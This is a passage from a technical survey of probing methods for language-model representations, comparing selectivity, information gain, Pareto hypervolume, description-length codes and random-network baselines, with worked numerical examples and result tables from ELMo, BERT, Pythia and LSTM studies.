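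The derivation assumes that the control labels C are independent of the representation R, which, as we have seen, is false for word-type labels. Correcting this changes only the constant in selectivity's error, but K_C then means something quite different. If the labels were independent, a control probe would only have to learn how common each label is, and K_C would be close to zero for almost any reasonable probe. With word-type labels, K_C measures how far the probe falls short of memorising the labels of thousands of words, and it varies greatly from probe to probe.

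In an appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms. To show this, they also assumed that the control function's output is independent of the real label. This assumption is false for the control functions Pimentel and colleagues used, since fastText vectors alone reduce the uncertainty about English tags from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

Both criteria take a control cross-entropy and subtract the probe's cross-entropy on the real task. They can therefore disagree whenever the two control scores change differently. Suppose we compare a small and a large probe on the same representation, with these invented cross-entropies in bits:

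| Probe | Real task | Control task | Real task from fastText | Selectivity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The large probe is much better at memorising random labels but no better at tagging from fastText. The small probe scores higher on selectivity, while the large one scores higher on information gain.

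To test how well the two criteria agree, Zhu and Rudzicz ranked their roughly 10,000 probe settings by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by information gain, measured in cross-entropy. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two criteria would put a random pair of settings in the same order about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

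They nevertheless said that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations were about as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. They called these same-criterion correlations strong baselines, but they ranged from 0.06 to 0.18, and matching such low values doesn't show strong agreement. Their derivation also concerns selectivity and gain when both are measured in cross-entropy, and they did not report the correlation between those two measures.

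The evidence better supports a looser similarity. Under both criteria, stopping training before 24,000 steps could hurt, a small amount of weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than the simplest ones. So the criteria may lead to similar rules of thumb, but a researcher can't substitute one for the other.

### Pareto probing

The same group soon tried to measure ease of extraction. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough by itself, because judging by accuracy alone ends up measuring the information in the sentence, and judging by simplicity alone can make vectors that encode only word identity look best. They therefore proposed training many probes on each representation and plotting the probes' accuracy against their complexity.

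A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and we have three probes: A with complexity 0.2 and 80% accuracy, B with 0.5 and 90%, and C with 0.6 and 88%. B is simpler and more accurate than C, so only A and B are on the Pareto frontier. The hypervolume is the area under this frontier. Between 0.2 and 0.5 the best available accuracy is 80%, and from 0.5 to 1 it is 90%, so the area is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. The hypervolume is larger for representations on which simple probes reach high accuracy.

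The result depends on how we define complexity, and they tried four measures:

| Measure | What it measures | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The number of independent directions that the weight matrix W uses | Linear |
| Nuclear norm | The sum of the singular values of W, roughly its overall size | Linear |
| Label-shuffled | Training accuracy after shuffling the labels over individual tokens | Any |
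| Fully shuffled | Training accuracy after shuffling both the words and the labels | Any |

The label-shuffled measure is the training accuracy of a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. It shows differences in capacity here because most of the treebanks have far more tokens than a small probe can memorise.

All of the measures depend on the representation as well as the probe. If we multiply every representation by ten, a linear probe can divide its weights by ten and make the same predictions, with a nuclear norm ten times smaller. So the norm is only comparable between representations on a similar scale. The label-shuffled measure depends on whether tokens of the same word share a vector. fastText gives every token of "the" the same vector, so no probe can fit different shuffled labels for them. BERT gives each token its own vector, which makes the same probe look more complex. This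 probably favours fastText in comparisons of hypervolume.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues first tested part of speech and dependency labels in five languages. When they measured probe complexity by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy for the simplest probes in every language. On part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT was less accurate than fastText or one-hot vectors at every level of complexity. They suggested this was because word identity matters most for these tasks and a simple probe can't use much else.

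Another likely cause of the one-hot result is that training also adjusted the one-hot vectors, while the penalty covered only the weight matrix W. The probe could therefore store its lookup table in the vectors without adding to its measured complexity. Fixed random vectors identify words just as well, but the probe can't store anything in them. On Basque parts of speech, their hypervolume was 0.58, compared with 0.84 for one-hot vectors and 0.85 for BERT.

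A real lookup table scored 72% to 87% on part of speech and 58% to 68% on dependency labels. Since such shallow methods did so well, the researchers turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find each word's parent. They used a standard neural parser but removed the component that reads context, so that any information about context had to come from the representation. These are the hypervolumes under the label-shuffled measure:

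| Language | Part of speech: fastText | Part of speech: BERT | Dependency labels: fastText | Dependency labels: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
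| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In four of the five languages, BERT's lead is largest on parsing. The exception is Marathi, perhaps because its treebank is so small. In English, the lead is 0.04 on part of speech and 0.17 on parsing. In the earlier eleven-language study, BERT had seemed to offer little more than fastText. *Pareto Probing* concludes that contextual vectors contain much more usable syntax than non-contextual ones, and that researchers need harder tasks to see it.

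Two members of the group, Pimentel and Cotterell, later disputed the need for harder tasks. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they argued that part-of-speech labelling is hard enough if the probe gets little data. They defined Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much a representation helps a learner that has seen only N labelled examples. It is zero when N is zero and approaches the ordinary mutual information as N grows, provided that the learner's family of probes includes the true distribution. At intermediate values of N, processing a representation can increase its Bayesian mutual information, and overfitting can make the quantity negative.

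Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 different amounts of data, from a single example to a whole treebank. On English parts of speech, fixed random vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it with more data, as we would expect if both contain the same information and differ only in how easy it is to extract. On English dependency labels with very little data, fastText already helped, but BERT and similar models hurt predictions because the probes overfitted their large vectors. So which representation is better can depend on how many examples the probe is trained on. Description length turns a similar learning curve into a single number.

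## Description length: charging the probe for its effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes scoring a representation by how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This codelength accounts for the probe as well as the labels, so if two probes reach the same accuracy, the one that needed fewer training examples or fewer weights gets the better score.

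### What Alice has to send

Suppose Alice has n representations, x₁ to x_n, and their labels, y₁ to y_n. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she can use the uniform code, which spends the same number of bits on each of the K possible labels:

L_unif = n log₂ K

If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, she can give shorter codes to labels that have a high probability under the probe. The total length is then, to within one bit,

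L_p = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the examples instead of averaged. A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe. A probe that has memorised every label would bring L_p close to zero, but Alice would then have to send him the memorised labels as part of the probe. Voita and Titov used two codes whose lengths account for this extra information. In practice, researchers compute the code lengths directly from the losses, without transmitting anything.

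### The variational code

One option is to send the probe's weights first and then the labels. Sending every weight at the same high precision would be wasteful, because many weights can change a good deal without affecting the predictions. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Alice then picks a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be precise and wide for the others. The codelength is

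L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i) ]

The KL divergence between β and α is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The other term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over probes with weights θ drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, so a more precise weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe's description.

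For example, a single weight might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β is identical to the prior, encoding the weight takes 0 bits. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. Each further decimal digit of precision adds about 3.3 bits.

Voita and Titov instead chose a prior that favours weights near zero. Training with this prior removes whole units that the probe can do without, so the experimenter also learns how large a probe the task needs.

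### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks, without sending any weights. They first agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code, and both train a probe on it. Since their training is identical, they get the same probe, which Alice uses to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

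If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, and θ_i are the weights after training on the first t_i examples, the codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}}), summed over i from 1 to S−1

The first term is the code length of the first block under a uniform code. Each term in the sum is the code length of a new block under a probe that has not yet trained on it.

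Suppose we have 1,000 examples with four possible labels, and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. We probe two representations, A and B, with these invented losses in bits per label:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | Loss, A | Bits, A | Loss, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.6 | 320 |
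| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 1.0 | 600 |
| Total | | | 560 | | 1,310 |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits. Dividing that by the codelength gives a compression of 3.6 for A and 1.5 for B. Even if B's probe eventually became as accurate as A's, B would still have the longer code, because its early blocks took more bits to encode.

The online code has no separate term for the probe, but we can estimate one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this term as the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the probe trained on all 1,000 labels of A has an average loss of 0.25 bits per label, the labels account for 250 bits of the code and the probe for the remaining 310.

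We can also write the online code length in terms of the penalty K from the mutual-information argument. On average, each label after the first block takes H(T | R) + K_i bits to encode, where K_i is the penalty for the imperfect probabilities of the probe trained on t_i examples. Pimentel and colleagues tried to make K as small as possible, whereas the online code length includes the penalties from all the probes used for encoding, even the early ones trained on little data. It therefore measures ease of extraction as well as information.

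For a control task, H(C | R) is zero, so the entire codelength is the cost of learning the labels.

### The part-of-speech control task, measured in bits

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. Their default probe was the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which had shown low selectivity. They included layer 0, the word vectors that ELMo computes before it uses any context. The uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits for the 950,028 training tokens.

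| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real (kilobits) | Online code: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

(The accuracies are for the test set, while Hewitt and Liang reported the development set.)

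At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, yet the random labels have a code almost twice as long. Voita and Titov concluded that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not. But the accuracies are not exactly wrong. Layer 0 gives "love" the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can't tell the noun from the verb, whereas the control label of "love" never changes. Once the probe has learned the control labels, they are more predictable from these vectors than the real tags are, but accuracy doesn't measure how much training the probe needed to learn them.

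Codelength separates the tasks so reliably partly because random labels can't be compressed. Nothing in the text or the network predicts a word's control label, so Alice has to encode it in full the first time the word appears. Suppose the training data has 40,000 word types and the label distribution has an entropy of 4 bits. Any code would then need at least 160 kilobits on average over random draws of the labels, whatever the network or probe. The real tags at layer 1 take only 96 kilobits.

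The variational code shows where the extra bits go. Before training, each probe had 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training had removed the units it could spare, these remained:

| ELMo layer | Real task: inputs, hidden 1, hidden 2 | Control task: inputs, hidden 1, hidden 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

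At layer 1, the probe for real tags keeps about 40,000 weights, including those to the 45 outputs, and the control probe keeps about 300,000. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by trial and error, whereas the variational code sets the size during training. The smaller probe is no less accurate, reaching 97.7% at layer 1.

### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight were more accurate on the control task and two were more accurate on the real one. The control task had the longer code every time.

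| ELMo layer | Online code: real task, range over ten designs (kilobits) | Online code: control task, range over ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On the real task the ranges are narrow and don't overlap, so layer 1 ranks first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last with every design. Across five random seeds, the codelengths of the layers also stayed well apart, but the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%).

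Voita and Titov concluded that codelength removes the need to search for good probe settings. This is convincing for the real task, but on the control task the codelength at layer 1 rises by two thirds as the probes get smaller, because small probes are bad at memorising. Anyone reporting the gap between the two codelengths therefore still has to choose a probe size, much as with selectivity.

### Why codelength prefers layer 1

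Selectivity ranks ELMo's layer 2 highest, but codelength favours layer 1. The rankings differ only because Voita and Titov judged the layers by the real task alone. If we instead subtract the real codelength from the control codelength, we get 129 kilobits at layer 0, 419 at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, so layer 2 ranks highest even when measured in bits.

So the disagreement is about what a probing score should reflect. Layer 2 gains selectivity by making word identity harder to extract, but codelength falls only when the tags become easier to learn, and they take about 20% more bits to encode with layer 2 than with layer 1.

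For most purposes I would trust the codelength ranking more, since hiding a word's identity is not the same as representing its part of speech. But the ranking doesn't rule out Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes do well on layer 1 because they can easily recognise words there. Memorising each word's tag separately makes the code longer, but a probe could keep it short by combining easily recognised words with grammatical groupings among their vectors.

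### The answer depends on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raised the more basic objection that codelength depends on the size of the dataset. Codelength is a sum over the dataset's labels, so it grows without limit as the dataset grows if the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label. The ranking of two representations can also change with dataset size.

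They illustrated this with a puzzle. Each input is a string of d random bits, labelled by whether certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones. One representation is the raw string, and the other is just the correct label, flipped with probability α.

Suppose d is 1,000 and α is 0.1. A probe can use the noisy label from the first example, but the noisy label is sometimes wrong, so encoding each true label takes about 0.47 bits however large the dataset is. With the raw strings, an ideal probe can solve for the secret positions once it has 1,000 linearly independent examples. Until then each new label takes about 1 bit, and afterwards labels take no bits, for a total of 1,000 bits. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code for datasets of up to about 2,100 examples, beyond which the raw strings do.

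With real data too, the representation that gives the shortest code can depend on the number of labelled examples. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on those digits gave the shortest code with 60 labelled images, but a network trained to recognise objects in photographs gave the shortest code with 31,936.

They also repeated the ELMo experiment with the same probe design at different dataset sizes:

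| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Surplus description length, ε = 0.1 | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 40,883 | more than 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

With 461 labels, the plain word vectors of layer 0 rank first, so a researcher with a small treebank could conclude that ELMo's contextual layers make parts of speech harder to learn. With the large dataset, layer 1 ranks first, as in the original experiment.

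### Aiming for a fixed loss

The last two columns are the alternatives that Whitney and colleagues proposed. Both require the experimenter to state in advance what loss ε counts as solving the task. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i examples. The surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i from 1 to infinity

It counts only the bits above ε, so it stops growing once the probe's loss reaches ε. The ε sample complexity, a simpler measure, is the smallest number of examples n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

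In our example with representations A and B, let ε be 0.4 bits. For A, the surplus is 100 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1, or 220 bits, and the probe first meets the target after training on 400 examples. If we add 1,000 examples at a loss of 0.3, the codelength rises from 560 to 860 bits but the surplus stays at 220 bits. For B, no probe meets the target, so we know only that the surplus is more than 910 bits and that the task needs more than 400 examples.

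An advantage of both measures is that they can give an inconclusive result. With 461 labels, they gave only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers, while codelength still produced a ranking. With the full dataset, both measures and codelength ranked layer 1 best, but the two measures showed its advantage more clearly. Layer 1 needed about half as many labels as layer 2 to reach the target, although this ratio is rough because the researchers tested only a limited number of dataset sizes.

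However, the ranking can now depend on ε. In the puzzle with secret positions, the noisy label never reaches a loss of 0.2 bits, so the raw string ranks higher at that target. If the target is 0.5 bits, the noisy label reaches it almost immediately, while the raw string has a surplus of about 500 bits. Whitney and colleagues recommend that research benchmarks set ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. In applications, ε should depend on what the system needs to do. I think depending on ε is better than depending on dataset size, because an experimenter can justify a target loss, while the size of a dataset is usually arbitrary.

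### Other choices that change the number

The choice of blocks also affects the codelength. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the dataset, roughly doubling each time up to 100%. The ten probes this requires train on about as many examples in total as one probe trained on the full dataset, so the method takes little computation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the classical code has one block per example, and that researchers use coarser blocks to save computation.

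Coarser blocks usually give longer codes. If we merge the second and third blocks in our example, the probe trained on 100 labels encodes the next 300, and A's codelength rises from 560 to 620 bits. The size of the first block also limits compression, even for a perfect probe. The maximum is 10 if the block contains 10% of the labels and 1,000 if it contains 0.1%. Compression scores from papers with different schedules therefore aren't directly comparable.

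Differences in dataset size and label balance can also make compression scores misleading. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare languages with different numbers of speech sounds. Dividing by the uniform code removes the obvious effect of dataset size, but not the effect of having more data to learn from. In our example, the extra 1,000 examples raise A's compression from 3.6 to 4.7 without any change in the representation. Unequal label frequencies also inflate the score. If 99% of examples have one label and 1% have another, a probe that learns only these frequencies gets a compression of about 12 without using the representation. When labels are this unequal, their entropy is a better reference point than the uniform code.

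The length of the variational code depends on the prior α and on the kinds of distribution that Alice can choose for β. In 2018, Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes for image classifiers were much longer than online codes. Voita and Titov got similar lengths from both codes and speculated that the earlier gap was due to the particular variational method used. The agreement between the codes is reassuring for these probes and tasks, but a researcher who uses a different prior should check it again.

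The online code depends on the order of the examples as well as the learning rate, the stopping rule and everything else about training, so a careful study averages over several orders. Voita and Titov stop training their standard probes based on the loss on a development set of 40,117 labelled tokens. If they do the same for the probes in the online code, Bob needs those labels too, but the codelength doesn't include them. This probably changes little in a comparison between layers, since the probes for every layer would use the same development set.

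*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) also points out that the method needs categorical labels, so it can't directly score a probe that predicts distances between words in a syntax tree. The same paper measured codelengths for phrase types on many versions of CoVe, a set of contextual word vectors. Versions whose own cross-entropy ranged from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable codelengths, so codelength doesn't always separate models better than ordinary scores do.

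### Gender in BERT, and fifty runs of Pythia

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to test methods for reducing gender bias, comparing several models before and after debiasing. Their probes predicted a person's gender from a model's representation of a short biography, drawn from a dataset of 396,347. One of the methods, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model on text with the gendered words replaced.

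The table gives their compression scores for the final layer. Their text defines compression as the online code length divided by the uniform code length, but the values make sense only as uniform divided by online. With two gender labels, the uniform code uses 1 bit per biography, so we can convert each score back into bits.

| Model | Compression | Bits per biography |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, original | 23.08 | 0.043 |
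| BERT-large, retrained with counterfactual data | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large, counterfactual data applied afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base, original | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base, extra dropout applied afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar concluded that retraining with counterfactual data was the most effective method, and the scores support that. Retraining halved the compression, but gender remained very easy to extract, because the probe's code was 96% shorter than the uniform code on the original BERT-large and still 92% shorter after retraining. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar acknowledge that no method removed gender information completely.

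The result for dropout is weaker. After the extra dropout, BERT-base's outputs showed slightly less bias on all three of their tests, but compression rose. They took this as a sign that the method doesn't reliably suppress gender information. The rise is only 0.002 bits per biography, so although it shows that dropout didn't help, it is weak evidence that dropout made the representations worse.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used the variational code to study how models change during training. They trained linear probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, at many points in 50 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They divided each codelength by the codelength for the untrained model, so lower ratios are better.

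The ratios began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 and levelled off near step 10,000. The curves were very similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.98. On syntactic tasks the final ratios hardly depended on size, but on semantic tasks, such as recognising names, models with more than 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower. Ordinary classification scores improved with size on both kinds of task. Relative to the untrained versions, syntax was apparently about as easy to extract from the smaller models as from the larger ones, even though the smaller models' probes made more mistakes.

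### Random labels and what a model absorbs

Random labels can be compressed when a control task gives each recurring unit a fixed label. In the ELMo experiment, the online code compressed the control labels by factors of 7 to 17. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model for predicting time series, states that a selective probe should compress the real task but not its control, whose code should be at least about as long as the uniform code. This is right for a plain label shuffle, but not for control tasks with fixed labels.

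Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a measure that makes this difference explicit. They study fine-tuning, and want to know whether it draws out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. Their excess description length starts from the online codelength and subtracts what the labels would cost under the final model, using its loss on new data:

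EDL = L_online − n × L_test

They chose the test loss because the best achievable loss, which one version of the surplus description length needs, is usually unknown. For probes, this choice also fixes a problem with how we split the online code earlier. Suppose we label 1,000 examples by coin toss, and the online code takes about 1,000 bits. If the final probe has memorised every label, its training loss is near zero, so the earlier split attributes all 1,000 bits to the probe. But its loss on new examples averages at least 1 bit, so the excess description length is about zero, or negative if memorising has made the probe overconfident.

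Donoway and colleagues suggest using this near-zero value to check measurements, since a clearly positive value means that the data contained something learnable. A word-type control task would also give a clearly positive value. Researchers still need the control task to find out how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words, however they measure description length.

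## Untrained networks and shuffled vectors as baselines

To find out what training contributed to a probe's score, a researcher can run the same probe on a network with random weights. The sentences, labels and architecture stay the same, but the network has learned nothing that could contribute to the score. A control task instead keeps the trained network and replaces the labels.

### How much to randomise

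Full re-initialisation randomises every weight, including the vectors for individual words or word fragments. A more limited baseline keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them, which isolates what those layers learned to do with context. Proj0, the baseline for ELMo, kept the trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 in the prompting study was fully re-initialised.

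Random layers still carry context. In a simple recurrent network, the state at word t is h_t = tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1}), where x_t is the word's vector and W and U are weight matrices. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly linear, so

h_t ≈ Wx_t + UWx_{t−1} + U²Wx_{t−2} + …

Each earlier word passes through a different random matrix and leaves its own trace in the state. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn to read these traces. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they keep a random network fixed and train only a classifier on top of it.

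### An untrained LSTM that tags almost as well

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep from earlier words) on language modelling, translation, predicting neighbouring sentences and autoencoding. They left one LSTM untrained as a baseline. Their MLP probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 detailed categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

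The table gives the accuracy of each network's best layer. The lookup gives every word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Task | Share of probe data | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 79.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
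| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind on part of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network and the lookup, though only slightly below the lookup on supertags. With this little data, its best layer for part of speech was the random word vectors. The first recurrent layer scored lower, at 74.5%, so mixing in random context made the tags harder to predict.

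Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and the tags that went with them. Such memorising takes many examples, because most combinations are rare. They tested this by training probes to take a single hidden state and identify the word at another position in the sentence, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained network did better at this than probes on any trained one.

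Neighbouring words were therefore harder to recover from the trained networks, yet tagging was still better, so these networks must have contained useful information beyond the identity of those words. The word test shows that word identities were available to the tagging probe, but it does not show that the probe used them. However, the collapse with less data is separate evidence for the same explanation, because we would expect it from memorisation.

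Earlier researchers had found that probes predict part of speech more accurately from the first layer of translation models than from the second. The untrained LSTM has the same pattern, with accuracy of 93.8% on the first layer and about 90.4% on the second, so the architecture alone can produce the difference.

### Random layers over trained word vectors

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random orthonormal matrices in every layer above. They used seven tasks:

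- part of speech
- the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase
- the dependency relation between two words
- the type of a named entity, such as a place
- semantic roles, such as who performed an action
- coreference, whether two phrases refer to the same thing
- the relation between two nouns, such as an instrument and its user

These are the results for the first layer, with online codelengths in kilobits:

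| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Code: word vectors only | Code: random layer | Code: trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
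| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Noun relations | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy differs by only 2 points between the trained and random networks, but the labels take about 50% more bits to encode with the random layer. Codelength distinguishes the two networks better because it also reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the random layer.

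Voita and Titov concluded that random layers gain at most half as much from context as trained ones. That holds for these results if we compare compression ratios, but not for every task if we count the bits saved relative to the word vectors alone. By that count, the random layer saves 62% as much as the trained layer on part of speech and 68% as much on dependency relations, but only 12% on phrase type and about 9% on semantic roles. On coreference, it makes the code longer. How much training matters therefore depends heavily on the task.

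The two random layers had almost identical codelengths on every task, whereas in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM the second layer was clearly worse than the first. This is probably because orthonormal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, while Zhang and Bowman drew small weights between −0.1 and 0.1. How the random weights are drawn is part of the baseline, so a paper needs to report it.

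Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, tried both kinds of randomisation. They had 247 tasks in 42 languages, in which a probe predicted a word's case, gender, number or tense from 2,000 training sentences. Their average accuracies were:

| What the probe receives | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
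| Random layers over trained embeddings | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully random model | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Nothing (always guessing the most common label) | 41.0 | 41.0 |

They also hid neighbouring words or scrambled the word order. This changed the random models' accuracy by less than one point, so probes on those models relied almost entirely on the target word. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM made neighbouring words easy to recover, but these random transformers apparently did not, at least for a probe with 2,000 examples.

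Random layers can also lower probing scores. When Acs and colleagues probed the trained embedding layers directly, they got about 80% for multilingual BERT and 82% for XLM-RoBERTa, well above the scores with random layers on top. A trained network that outscores random layers may therefore be no better than its own embedding layer, so researchers should report both comparisons.

### What the baseline subtracts

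A fully random network still has a tokeniser, an architecture and a distinct vector for each token. A probe's score on this network measures how well the probe can do the task using only these and its own labelled data.

The tokeniser can contribute a good deal to an untrained network's score. Multilingual BERT splits the target words in the morphology tasks into 3.1 pieces on average, and an ending that marks case or tense often becomes a piece of its own. A probe can learn which case or tense such an ending marks even if the ending's vector is random. The fully random XLM-RoBERTa scores 3 points higher than the fully random BERT, although both have 12 layers of the same width. XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary is about twice as large, which probably explains most of the difference.

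Probes on random models may pick up little more than word identity. Acs and colleagues decided against using these models as baselines for that reason, but it is a reason to report them. Always guessing the most common label gets 41%, while a probe on an untrained network gets 67% to 70%, so comparing the trained models with the 41% baseline makes them look more impressive than they should.

Training may have added something to a network's representations even if a probe also scores well on an untrained network. The probe on the untrained network may be memorising word combinations, while the probe on the trained network uses a grouping that the network learned. The gap between their scores also depends on how much training data the probes get. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results, the gap for the same pair of networks was 3 points with all the data and 15 with 1% of it. Reporting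 the gap at several amounts of data is therefore more informative than reporting it at one.

A weak score is also ambiguous. It can mean that the probe needs something the network learned, or that the random weights made word identity too hard to recover, as probably happened with the prompting probe on GPT-2.

### Shuffled and random vectors

A cheaper way to change the representation is to keep the trained network and rearrange its vectors. If we permute the vectors over all examples, example i keeps its label y_i but gets the vector h_π(i), where π is the permutation. Writing j for π(i), the resulting pairs are

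(h_j, y_π⁻¹(j))

Shuffling all the vectors gives the same vector-label pairs as shuffling all the labels. The two are therefore the same control, and neither can measure how much a probe could memorise.

Permuting vectors within each word type is more useful for tagging. Suppose "love" occurs ten times in the test set, six times as a verb and four as a noun, and we randomly shuffle the ten vectors among these occurrences. The probe can still identify the word, but the vector no longer carries information about the sentence being tagged. The probe's best expected score is six out of ten, which it gets by always predicting "verb". If it scored ten out of ten with the original vectors, the other four correct tags came from context.

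Random vectors can remove everything or preserve word identity, depending on how we draw them:

| Vectors the probe receives | What it can still use |
|---|---|
| Real vectors, permuted over all tokens | Label frequencies |
| Real vectors, permuted within each word type | Word identity, and learned similarities between words |
| One fixed random vector per word type | Word identity, for words in the probe's training data |
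| A new random vector for every token | Label frequencies |

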